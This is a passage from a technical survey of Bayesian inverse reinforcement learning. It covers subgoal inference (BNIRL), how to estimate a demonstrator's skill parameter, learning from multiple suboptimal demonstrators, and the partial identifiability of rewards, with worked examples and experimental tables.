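The demonstrators in all three experiments always chose optimal actions for their current goal, although they sometimes moved the wrong way by chance. The experiments therefore don't test whether BNIRL can distinguish a mistake from a change of goal.

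In principle, the Chinese restaurant process provides some protection against mistaking a slip for a subgoal. Suppose 30 steps head for the gate and one step heads away from it. If the Boltzmann model gives the odd step a probability of 0.02, leaving it in the gate group has a weight of 30 × 0.02 = 0.6. With η = 1, four possible moves, and candidate subgoals spread equally in all directions, a new group has an average weight of about 0.25. The sampler then gives the step its own group about 29% of the time. If the observer has more confidence in the demonstrator, and so sets α high enough to lower the odd step's probability to 0.001, this rises to 89%, and the sampler usually treats the slip as a separate subgoal.

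Šošić and colleagues argue that BNIRL is too sensitive to such noise because it ignores when each step happened. They replace the Chinese restaurant process with a version that links each step to one other step or to itself, and steps connected by links form a group. The probability that step d links to step d′ is proportional to f(|t_d − t_d′|), where t_d and t_d′ are the times the steps were recorded and f decreases as the gap grows. An isolated slip in the middle of a long walk therefore tends to stay in the same group as its neighbours. For demonstrators whose aims don't change, a second version links states instead of steps, so that each state has only one subgoal. Šošić and colleagues report significantly better results than the original BNIRL on every task they tried, even when the true reward was spread over many states and the subgoal assumption was false.

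Timing can't distinguish a lasting mistake from an intended subgoal. A caretaker who walks to the end of the wrong corridor and comes back leaves the same record as one who meant to inspect that corridor.

### Goals the demonstrator never reached

Michini and How restrict the prior P(g) to states in the record, which assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal, though not necessarily by the best path. This restriction reduces the number of planning problems, in the second experiment from 400 to at most 75.

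BNIRL can't recover a goal the demonstrator never reached. If the caretaker turns back just before the gate, or the recording stops too early, the method will place the subgoal short of the gate. If a demonstrator fails every time, such as someone who always spills the coffee they are carrying, BNIRL can only choose subgoals from the failed attempts. This is a serious limitation for an observer who wants the ideal demonstrator's policy, because the behaviour of demonstrators who always fail differs most from what they intended.

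The restriction can also make the explanation needlessly complicated. Šošić and colleagues describe two paths that head for the same distant goal but stop before they meet. A single subgoal beyond both paths would explain them, but BNIRL has to give each path its own subgoal.

Allowing every state to be a subgoal would be a simple remedy, though it would require more planning. However, Šošić and colleagues show that the Boltzmann model itself favours nearby subgoals. As with the worker and the cart, wrong steps become more likely further from the goal, because discounting shrinks the gap between the Q-values. Suppose that c = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, and that the demonstrator can stay at the subgoal and keep collecting its reward. In a long corridor, the probability of the right step under the model is then 82% from two steps away, but only 63% from twelve. A series of steps towards a distant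 gate is therefore stronger evidence for a subgoal near the end of the recorded path than for the gate.

The model also favours corners and edges of a grid. An agent that tries to leave the grid bounces back, so it can collect the reward at a border state more often. Šošić and colleagues reduce both effects by rescaling the Q-values in each state:

Q′(s, a) = (Q*(s, a) − lowest Q-value in s) / (highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s)

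The best action now always scores 1 and the worst 0, so distance matters much less. The scale of the reward no longer affects the model's predictions either. But the rescaling also removes a useful feature of the Boltzmann model, that serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. In a state with two actions, the worse action now has the same probability whether it is slightly worse or much worse.

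### From subgoals to a policy

To turn a list of subgoals into a policy, an agent needs a way to choose which one to pursue. Michini and How suggest adding up the probabilities over all possible actions to find the most probable group of recorded steps for the current state, then pursuing that group's subgoal. Šošić and colleagues point out that this makes the state irrelevant, because the action probabilities add up to one for every subgoal and only the size of each group remains. If more of the recorded steps headed for the gate than for the office, the agent goes to the gate from every state, even when it has just been there.

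Alternatively, Michini and How have the agent follow the subgoals as waypoints, in the order the demonstrator reached them. This comes closer to the ideal demonstrator's policy, since the agent can take the best route between waypoints instead of repeating the demonstrator's mistakes along the way. The agent still repeats any mistake in the order of the waypoints, and any mistake that BNIRL has turned into a waypoint. This method also needs the time of each step, although the inference doesn't use it.

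### Waypoints for a quadrotor

Arora and Doshi note that BNIRL's likelihood takes a lot of computation when the state space is large or the demonstrations are long. Michini's thesis reduces this computation by planning only where necessary. The program starts with the demonstrated states and their neighbours, simulates the best policy found so far, and adds any new states the simulation reaches. On grids with more than 1,000 states, this was roughly ten times as fast as full planning and increased the loss only slightly.

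Even this is too slow for a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors. A simplified model that moves in only two dimensions has six state variables, and a modest grid over one square metre needs more than ten billion states. Michini, Cutler and How (2013), in *Scalable reward learning from demonstration*, avoid both the grid and the Q-values. In the version in Michini's thesis, an existing controller proposes the action a_g for getting from state s to subgoal g, and the likelihood depends on how far the demonstrator's action is from it:

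P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−α‖a − a_g‖)

The controller can be very simple. In the thesis's tests, it outputs a velocity pointing straight from s to g. If actions are unrestricted, the normaliser is the same for every subgoal, so it cancels.

Michini first tried this on 1,000 recorded positions and velocities of pedestrians crossing a university building in Edinburgh. The method put subgoals at the four main places people were heading for. It also added a fifth, which Michini attributes to noise in the velocity data.

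In the quadrotor tests, a person carried the switched-off aircraft by hand while cameras recorded its position and angle. BNIRL reduced the path to four subgoals, one at each corner of the path, and a working quadrotor then flew through them as waypoints. When the person moved at random between the corners of a square, the method again found the four corners. From a hand-held flip, it inferred one subgoal at the bottom and another at the top, where the quadrotor was upside down, and the real quadrotor performed the flip. The sampling took about three seconds, and the whole process from demonstration to flight took about ten.

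The restriction to visited states caused no problems here, because the person could move the quadrotor through every important position. Michini judged the flights by how closely they matched the hand-held path. The tests therefore show that a few subgoals can reproduce a manoeuvre, but they don't measure whether the quadrotor improved on an imperfect demonstration.

### Driving manoeuvres and Gaussian processes

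Many continuous tasks have no ready-made controller, so Michini also developed a version of BNIRL that plans in continuous spaces. A reward at a single point is useless in these spaces because the demonstrator will almost never hit the point exactly. Michini therefore spreads each reward over nearby states with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. With one data point at the subgoal, the mean of the Gaussian process peaks there and falls smoothly with distance.

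The candidate subgoals are again demonstrated states, but the program skips any that lie too close to an earlier candidate. Gaussian processes, used here a second time, approximate the Q-values, with the demonstrated states as training points. This approximation requires a model of the dynamics but not a grid of states.

With continuous actions, the normaliser of the Boltzmann model is an integral. Michini replaces it with a maximum:

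score(a | s, g) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / max exp(αQ*(s, b))

where the maximum is over all actions b. The optimal action always scores 1, even if every other action is equally good. This brings back a version of the problem with the 2007 formula, because a subgoal that leaves the demonstrator indifferent gets a perfect score for any behaviour. For the courier who took route A on eight days and route B on two, with α = 2, "equal" would score 1 and "A is better by 1" would score e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The correct normaliser favours A.

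Michini tested the method on a remote-controlled car. The state consisted of the car's forward and sideways speeds, its turning rate and its wheel speed, so a subgoal was a way of moving rather than a place. A person drove the car for 30 seconds, making both ordinary turns and turns in which it drifted sideways. With α = 25, the method settled on six subgoals within about 200 iterations. They corresponded to stopping, driving straight, turning left, turning right, drifting left and drifting right.

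The method grouped consecutive moments together although it had no information about time. When Michini added ten more 30-second drives with the same kinds of manoeuvre, the number of subgoals stayed close to six. (Another test with the car varied α to estimate the driver's skill.)

Michini then turned each subgoal into an option, a policy with rules for when it may start and when it stops. The car could start a manoeuvre from states similar to those in the subgoal's group, and the manoeuvre ended when the car came close to the subgoal. For three of the six manoeuvres, Michini compared the car's own driving with the person's and found a close match. As with the quadrotor, this is evidence that the subgoals describe what the driver did, but it doesn't show whether the driver would have preferred a tighter or smoother turn.

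### Grouping whole demonstrations

Sometimes the goal differs between demonstrations but stays the same within each one, for example when several people with different tastes provide the data. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, handle this by combining Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process mixture, which uses the same prior over groupings as the Chinese restaurant process. They find the reward functions with a sampler that follows the slope of the posterior. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) also infers the groups and their rewards together, unlike earlier methods that need to know the number of groups.

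These rewards can be more complex than a single subgoal and can include things to avoid. But a method that gives each demonstration one reward can't explain the caretaker's round trip.

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, build on Choi and Kim's model and divide the work among several processors. They test the method on a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects. Half of the 20 demonstrations come from a demonstrator who likes red and dislikes blue, and half from one with the opposite tastes. After 500 rounds of sampling, the method sorted all 20 correctly, but a 300-round run with the same settings divided them into three groups instead of two.

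The inferred rewards were much less accurate than the inferred groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and inferred weights to vectors of length 1 and measured the distance between them. The average distance was 1.355, close to the 1.41 between perpendicular vectors. Maximum-entropy IRL, which fitted one reward to everyone, had a distance of 1.194, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

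To use several processors, the program gives each one a share of the demonstrations and merges the results after every round. The table shows runs of 100 rounds. An accuracy of 1 means the groups are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than random.

| Processors | Seconds | Speed-up | Accuracy of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
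| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

The accuracy drops sharply because each processor adjusts the reward weights separately. The program merges two groups only if their weights agree to within a millionth, so it soon counts one group as several. With 16 processors it reported 16 to 18 groups instead of two. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose updating the weights in one place and dividing only the work of assigning demonstrations to groups among the processors. The fourfold to fivefold speed-up isn't usable until someone tests that change.

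With a third kind of demonstrator, who liked black and disliked green, the method found the right number of groups, but its accuracy was only 0.58. More computing can't solve this problem. The grid happened to have no blue objects, so the demonstrator who liked blue was only avoiding red and often behaved like the one who liked black. On another grid that had red, blue and black objects, the accuracy was 0.48 because the paths still overlapped too much.

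## Estimating how skilled the demonstrators are

Most of the examples so far use an assumed value for the confidence parameter α. An observer can instead estimate α from the demonstrations, but the estimate always depends on what the observer assumes about the demonstrator's goals.

### The courier at other levels of skill

The courier took route A on eight days and route B on two. With α = 2, the posterior probability that A is better by 1 was about 84%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of α, using the same ten choices and three equally likely hypotheses.

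| α | A better by 1 | Equal | B better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.000005 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | negligible |
| 10 | 0.000002 | over 0.99999 | negligible |

With α = 0.1, a courier takes the better route only 52% of the time, so an observer learns little from ten choices. With α = 10, a courier who prefers A by 1 would take B about once in 22,000 days. If the courier takes B on two days out of ten, those choices look deliberate, and the observer concludes that the routes are equally good. The observer switches to this conclusion at an α of about 3.3.

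Taking A every day is optimal under both "A better" and "equal", so assuming a high α does no harm here. It would do harm if route A had a small toll. An observer who assumed α = 10 would then send the courier along B, while one who assumed α = 2 would probably pay the toll and use A.

### Only the product of skill and reward matters

If A is better than B by Δ, the Boltzmann probability of taking A is

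P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−αΔ))

The two unknowns appear only as the product αΔ, so Δ = 1 with α = 2 predicts the same behaviour as Δ = 20 with α = 0.1. The value of αΔ that best fits eight days out of ten is log 4, or about 1.39.

The near-certainty in the last row of the table therefore comes partly from the list of hypotheses, which included no value of Δ between 0 and 1. With α = 10, Δ = 0.14 makes the ten choices about seven times as probable as Δ = 0 does. An observer who lets Δ vary freely would again conclude that A is probably better, but only slightly better.

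The same holds in longer tasks, because multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies every Q-value by that constant. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem in two-player games where each player follows a Boltzmann rule. A careful player in a low-stakes game behaves just like a careless player in a high-stakes one. Virk et al. separate skill from stakes by fixing the overall size of the reward weights. They prove that the players' behaviour then determines both the weights and the skill level if the features have distinguishable effects and the players do not choose uniformly at random.

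The observer has to choose that overall size and may choose wrongly. Virk and colleagues tested sizes from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The skill estimate was wrong by a matching factor, but the relative weights of the features stayed accurate. An observer who wants the ideal demonstrator's policy needs only the relative weights, because rescaling a reward does not change which policy is optimal.

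### Three turning radii

The ambiguity is harder to resolve when the demonstrator may have several goals. Michini tested this with the remote-controlled car, using the subgoal method to estimate how many goals the driver had. The driver made right-hand turns of three clearly different radii, so the correct number of subgoals was three. Michini then varied α, running 50 trials of 1,500 sampling rounds at each value.

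| α | Subgoals found |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | One |
| 10 to 60 | About three |
| Above 60 | More than three |

With a low α, the method can explain the whole drive as one intended turn and a lot of clumsy steering. If α is very high, it treats every wobble as intentional and adds subgoals to account for it. Michini takes the wide range between these extremes as a sign that the method works with a rough choice of α.

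Michini also suggests using the same sweep to measure expertise. If the driver had been told to repeat one turn many times, the differences in radius would be errors, and the observer could raise α until the method consistently found more than one subgoal. For this drive, that happens at α = 10. This value would be the driver's score and a starting point for interpreting later drives.

The courier example shows why α has this effect. Suppose the courier's goal can differ from day to day, with a Chinese restaurant process as the prior over groupings (η = 1) and each group equally likely to favour A or B by 1. A single preference for A has 144 times the prior probability of the split in which the courier wanted A on the eight days and B on the other two. But under the single preference, the other two days are slips, and each slip divides its probability relative to the split by e^α. The split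 becomes more probable when e^(2α) exceeds 144, or α is above about 2.5.

We can't tell from the data alone which of Michini's two readings of the drive is right, because they differ in what the driver was asked to do, and the recorded states and actions don't include that. A perfectly skilled demonstrator with enough separate goals can explain any record, so the likelihood always favours more goals and more skill. Only the prior limits the number of goals. Tight clusters at three radii would be some evidence for three intended turns, because independent random errors around one radius would rarely produce them. But errors need not be independent, and a driver who holds the wheel too far over for several consecutive laps also produces a cluster.

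The score of 10 also has no meaning outside this experiment. Michini says the size of a subgoal's reward is not critical, but doubling it should have the same effect as doubling α, which would halve both thresholds. To compare two drivers, the observer must keep the reward size and the other settings the same.

Even if the demonstrator is skilled, the estimate of α may be low because the robot's model leaves out something the demonstrator cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a person who physically guides a household robot to keep cups closer to the table. The robot's model of what the person might care about does not include distance from the table, so none of its possible rewards explains the guidance well. The robot's estimate of α is therefore low for all of them, although the person is doing exactly what they intended.

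### Inferring reward and skill together

An observer can give α a prior and infer it along with the reward, instead of fixing its value. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis obtain their joint posterior over rewards and policies this way, since a reward and an α together determine a Boltzmann policy.

They use a gamma prior for α, which in their experiments has density exp(−α) and mean 1. If we apply this prior to the courier and average over α, the posterior is 75% for "A better by 1", 20% for "equal" and 5% for "B better by 1". If A is better, the most probable α is about 0.85. If the routes are equal, the choices carry no information about α, so its posterior is the same as its prior.

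The observer no longer has to pick one value of α, but the prior still matters. An exponential prior with a mean of 10 gives 54% to "A better" and 45% to "equal". Under "equal", the choices are equally probable at every α, however large, so a flat prior over all positive values fails by giving "equal" all the posterior probability.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a simple MCMC sampler:

1. Draw a new reward and a new α from their priors.
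2. Compute the optimal Q-values for that reward, and from these the Boltzmann policy.
3. Calculate the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy.
4. Accept the new reward and α with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one, or 1 if the ratio is larger.

The prior doesn't appear in the last step because the proposals already come from it. The printed algorithm divides the likelihood by the prior density, which would cancel the prior's effect and leave α with the flat prior that fails for the courier. The derivation in the text gives the correct ratio, so the division is probably a misprint.

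They tested this sampler on the same random MDPs and mazes as the 2007 method, with demonstrators whose α ranged from 1 to 21. In the mazes, a move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. After sampling, they computed an optimal policy for the estimated reward and summed its policy loss over all states. Across 100 random environments per setting, this policy consistently had a lower loss than the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Longer records improved the policy further, and its relative advantage did not depend on the number of states.

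A second sampler also inferred the rewards that the demonstrator received at each step, and it beat the demonstrator less consistently. Of the older methods, a game-theoretic one roughly matched the demonstrator but never did better. Reviewers objected that weighting all states equally might bias the comparison. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied that they had inspected the policies and found those from the first sampler strictly better.

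This is good evidence that an observer who doesn't know α in advance can learn a better policy than the one demonstrated. But the test favoured the method, because the demonstrators made exactly the kind of random errors that the model assumes. A Boltzmann demonstrator's most frequent action in a state tends to be the best one, so a program that copied only that action in each state might also have beaten the demonstrator. The experiments did not include such a program, so they don't show how much of the gain came from inferring a reward.

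Estimating α helps less when the demonstrator's errors are not random. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits α to simulated people with known biases. For extremely short-sighted or extremely optimistic people, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, so fitting α could not help recover the true one. In the short-sighted case, a Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, so a good fit was not evidence that the inferred reward was right.

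### Several demonstrators with a common goal

We can compare the skill of demonstrators who share a reward even without knowing their absolute skill. Suppose a second courier takes route A on 19 days out of 20. The best-fitting αΔ is 2.94, compared with 1.39 for the first courier. If both have the same Δ, the second courier's α is about 2.1 times as high. If they don't, the second courier may just care more about the difference between the routes.

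*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* gives each demonstrator a separate reward and α, each drawn from a common distribution that it also infers. The observer can then use what it has learned about the other demonstrators to interpret a short record from one of them. On random MDPs with 50 steps per demonstration and α between 2 and 8, this method beat the earlier single-task sampler. As the number of demonstrators grew, its advantage increased, while a version that assumed one reward for everybody slowly got worse.

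Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for a second kind of failing besides random error. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i acts on a distorted version of the shared reward r:

rᵢ = r + bᵢ

The bias bᵢ measures the demonstrator's inaccuracy, and αᵢ measures how precisely the demonstrator acts on the distorted reward. IRLEED uses soft Q-values and estimates the single most probable set of parameter values instead of computing a posterior.

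When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method repeatedly compares the features of each person's demonstrations with those that the current model predicts. It changes the shared weights in proportion to

Σ αᵢ × (observed features − predicted features)

so a demonstrator with twice the α has twice the influence. It also adjusts each bᵢ to bring the prediction closer to that person's behaviour. It raises αᵢ if the demonstrations score better under rᵢ than the model's predictions do, and lowers it if they score worse. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL treats everybody as one demonstrator, and Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the policy it recovers performs only as well as the demonstrators' average.

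The behaviour depends on r and bᵢ only through their sum, so the choices alone can't separate them. Suppose three couriers act as if A were better than B by 2, by 1 and by −1.5. A could really be better by 0.5, with biases of 1.5, 0.5 and −2, or B could really be better by 1, with biases of 3, 2 and −0.5. Both explanations predict the same choices. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of several best solutions and that they can't guarantee finding it. Their practical version penalises the squared biases, which here favours the first explanation because 0.5 is the average of the three perceived differences. This works if people's biases tend to cancel out, but a bias that everyone shares would become part of the inferred reward.

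Averaging has some theoretical support. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that each teacher's reward is a random perturbation of a common reward. They show that matching the teachers' average features then gives a policy that is approximately optimal for the common reward, and that no method can do better in the worst case.

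In a small grid world, IRLEED improved on maximum-entropy IRL by 30.3% on average, with the largest gains when the demonstrators were precise but biased. Beliaev and Pedarsani also built IRLEED on top of IQ-Learn and compared the two on simulated control tasks, with three demonstrators per dataset. The table covers methods that could also practise in the simulator, and gives each policy's score as a multiple of the best demonstrator's.

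| Task | Demonstrators' errors | Average demonstrator | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Random and biased | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Cartpole | Biased only | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Lunar Lander | Random and biased | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Lunar Lander | Biased only | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all four cases. The simulated biases came from randomly initialised neural networks, so nothing made them point in the same direction, which suits a method that averages them.

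On two Atari games, the researchers mixed demonstrations from a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. The frames in the human recordings had different colours and timing. Adding these recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 on Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Qbert, while IQ-Learn's scores barely changed. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED handled poor demonstrations better than IQ-Learn, but still did worse than when it learned from the best demonstrator alone. The researchers checked whether the inferred rewards were right only in the grid world, so the Atari and robot results measure only performance.

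### Bounds on suboptimality instead of a model of errors

All these methods rely on a formula for how skill affects action probabilities. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* also proposes an alternative, on the grounds that the Boltzmann formula is hard to justify. The observer infers the demonstrator's policy from the demonstrations, then uses a prior on how much value that policy loses compared with an optimal one. For a given limit on the loss, every reward under which the policy stays within that limit remains possible.

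*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses no prior and assumes known limits on how suboptimal the demonstrators are. It shows that adding suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one can greatly reduce the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues go further by removing the optimal demonstrator.

They describe demonstrator k by an occupancy dₖ, which gives the discounted share of time spent on each state-action pair. The shares add up to 1. The reward r assigns every pair a non-negative number, and these numbers also add up to 1, which fixes the scale. The loss of an occupancy d under r is

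L(r, d) = max Σ r(s, a)d̃(s, a) − Σ r(s, a)d(s, a)

where the maximum is over all occupancies d̃ that some policy can produce. This is the policy loss multiplied by 1 − γ. Each demonstrator comes with a declared bound εₖ, and the feasible reward set consists of all rewards that respect every bound:

F = {r : L(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k}

In the courier example, the rewards of the two routes add up to 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. Suppose A is actually better by 1. The first courier, who takes A 80% of the time, loses 0.2. If the observer correctly declares a bound of 0.2 on this loss, every reward that favours A is feasible, but so is any reward that favours B by up to 0.25. The second courier takes A 95% of the time and has a bound of 0.05. Adding this courier's constraint reduces B's greatest possible advantage to about 0.053.

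A bound that is too strict causes the same trouble as an α that is too high. If the observer assumes that the first courier loses at most 0.05, A can be better by at most 0.25, which excludes the true value. A bound of zero leaves only equality, while a bound of 1 excludes nothing.

### When another demonstrator helps

A new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that a demonstrator with occupancy d′ and bound ε′ removes at least one reward exactly when

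ε′ < max L(r, d′), taken over all rewards r that are still feasible

The second courier meets this condition. If B were better by 0.25, this courier would lose about 0.24, far more than the declared 0.05.

Checking the exact condition requires searching the feasible set, so the paper also gives a simpler one. The set is guaranteed to shrink if ε′ is less than the share of time the newcomer spends on pairs nobody visited before, divided by the number of pairs already visited. The proof uses a reward spread equally over the visited pairs. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it is feasible, but the newcomer loses value whenever they visit a new pair. The simpler condition is hard to meet. With 50 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends 10% of the time elsewhere, ε′ must be below 0.002.

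### Two routes to the ideal policy

Shrinking the set of feasible rewards is useful only if the remaining rewards lead to the right policy. Kim and colleagues define the gap as the largest loss of the ideal demonstrator's policy under any feasible reward. If the gap is zero, that policy is optimal under every reward in the set. Both of their recovery theorems assume that the bounds don't exclude any reward the observer wants to recover.

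The first theorem applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost ideally. If d* is the ideal occupancy, then

gap ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε)

where the minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators, with d and ε averaged using the same weights. The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences. The second courier alone gives a limit of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, while the actual gap is about 0.053.

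The second theorem doesn't require anyone to be close to ideal. Take any wrong reward r̃, under which the ideal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires a reference reward r′, under which the ideal policy is optimal, and a demonstrator k with two properties. Changing the reward from r′ to r̃ must increase the ideal policy's return by more than it increases demonstrator k's. And demonstrator k's loss under r′ must be within δ of the declared bound. The loss under the wrong reward splits into three parts:

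L(r̃, dₖ) = L(r̃, d*) + Σ(r̃ − r′)(d* − dₖ) + L(r′, dₖ)

The first part is more than δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least εₖ − δ. Their sum exceeds εₖ, so demonstrator k's bound rules out r̃. If such a reference reward and demonstrator exist for every wrong reward of this kind, the gap is at most δ. A slightly stronger condition guarantees that a finite number of demonstrators is enough.

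This result explains how poor demonstrators can jointly reveal a policy that none of them follows, but it requires very good information about their skill. The argument fails if the bound for demonstrator k is correct but much too loose, because the demonstrator then satisfies it by a wide margin.

Even a gap of zero doesn't identify a useful reward, because a reward that is equal everywhere is always feasible. To avoid selecting that reward, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random.

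### Where likelihoods and rankings go wrong

Kim and colleagues construct cases where other methods fail but their first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small gap. Suppose one good courier nearly always takes A, the better route, and many novices always take B. The novices' declared bound is 1, so they have no effect on the feasible set. A maximum-entropy method with a fixed, positive α for each courier still counts every novice as some evidence for B. If α is 5 for the good courier and 0.5 for the novices, 22 novices are enough for the method to estimate that B is better by at least 0.5.

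Estimating each α instead of fixing it would not help. Even with only two novices, the likelihood would be highest if the novices were experts who preferred B and the good courier chose at random. But an observer who knows that the novices are unreliable could set their α to zero, and their choices would then not affect the inference. The example therefore shows the value of knowing who is skilled more than it shows a flaw in likelihoods.

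The second example is a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. There are three actions, and the first is the best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two nearly always take the second, and one always takes the third. The data rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last, but don't rank those three against each other. Two comparisons favour the second action and one favours the first, so the method wrongly puts all the reward on the second. It would put all the reward on the first action if the data also ranked the first demonstrator above each of the two who prefer the second.

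### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an ideal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others'. The table shows the loss of the policy that is ideal under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower is better.

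| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasingly skilled | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The second series is more striking because no demonstrator came close to the ideal policy. It fits the prediction that broad coverage can make up for a lack of skill. However, the maximum-entropy method used α = 1 for every demonstrator instead of estimating skill, so the comparison doesn't show how well a method like IRLEED would have done. The feasible-set method also used a single bound, 0.1, for every demonstrator.

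In the other experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool.

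With the feasible-set method, this happened 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The average for maximum entropy was 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. But the feasible-set method had extra information, because the bad policy it used for comparison wrote "unknown" for every tool, the same mistake the demonstrators made. The experiment therefore shows that the method can combine partial skills when the observer knows how the demonstrators fail.

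### Where the bounds come from

The bounds can't come from the demonstrations alone, because calculating how much value a demonstrator loses requires the true reward, which the observer is trying to find. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable in practice. They suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them while checking how well the learned policy performs. That check needs a separate measure of performance, which also has to come from outside the demonstrations.

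An observer can sometimes learn how skilled demonstrators are by testing them on a task whose reward is known, or by giving them instructions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a person to give more demonstrations while paying attention to particular features of the task. It then assumes a high α for those features and a low α for the rest, with the same underlying reward for the earlier and later demonstrations. Because the robot specified the features, it doesn't have to infer from the person's movements what they were attending to. It still has to assume that someone who attends to a feature can also control it well.

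## Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even an observer who knows exactly how skilled the demonstrator is may be unable to recover the reward. This problem is separate from small samples and wrong models. If the behavioural model is right, the observer knows α and the dynamics, and the record is long enough to reveal the probability of every action in every state, many reward functions still fit the record equally well. Researchers call this partial identifiability.

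### Constant rewards

If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal. A constant reward can therefore explain any recorded behaviour, provided the observer assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and may choose freely between equally good actions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that further observation, even in new environments, can never rule this explanation out.

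The Boltzmann model can rule out a constant reward, because it predicts that a demonstrator with such a reward takes all actions equally often. But it can't determine the overall level of the rewards in a task that goes on forever, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged.

Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one of them, s₁. From there the demonstrator's preferred action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4, and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at s₁ would explain the returns, but so would a high reward at s₂ or at s₃, since s₁ is a way of reaching both. Knowing the exact probability with which the demonstrator chooses each action can help to separate such candidates, because each usually predicts a different strength of preference, but some rewards predict exactly the same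 probabilities.

### What the Boltzmann model leaves open

Let the reward depend on both the state and the action. When we compare two actions in the same state, the normaliser cancels:

log(P(a | s) / P(b | s)) = α(Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b))

The record therefore fixes the differences between the Q-values in each state. It is convenient to measure them from the best action. The advantage of an action is

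A(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The observer can calculate every advantage from the record, but learns nothing directly about the values V*(s).

Now choose any number V(s) for each state, and define the reward

R(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′)

The Q-values for this reward are A(s, a) + V(s). The largest advantage in each state is zero, so the largest Q-value is V(s), and V is the optimal value function for this reward. The advantages and the action probabilities are unchanged. Every choice of V therefore gives a reward that fits the record perfectly, and every reward that fits has this form.

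Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the corresponding result for demonstrators who use soft Q-values, and explain it by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent. That leaves n unknowns, one value for each state.

Any two rewards that fit the record differ by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing the optimal policy:

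R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward when the demonstrator enters state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) one step later, when the demonstrator leaves. After discounting, the two amounts cancel. Over a whole path only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the path starts, not on what the demonstrator does.

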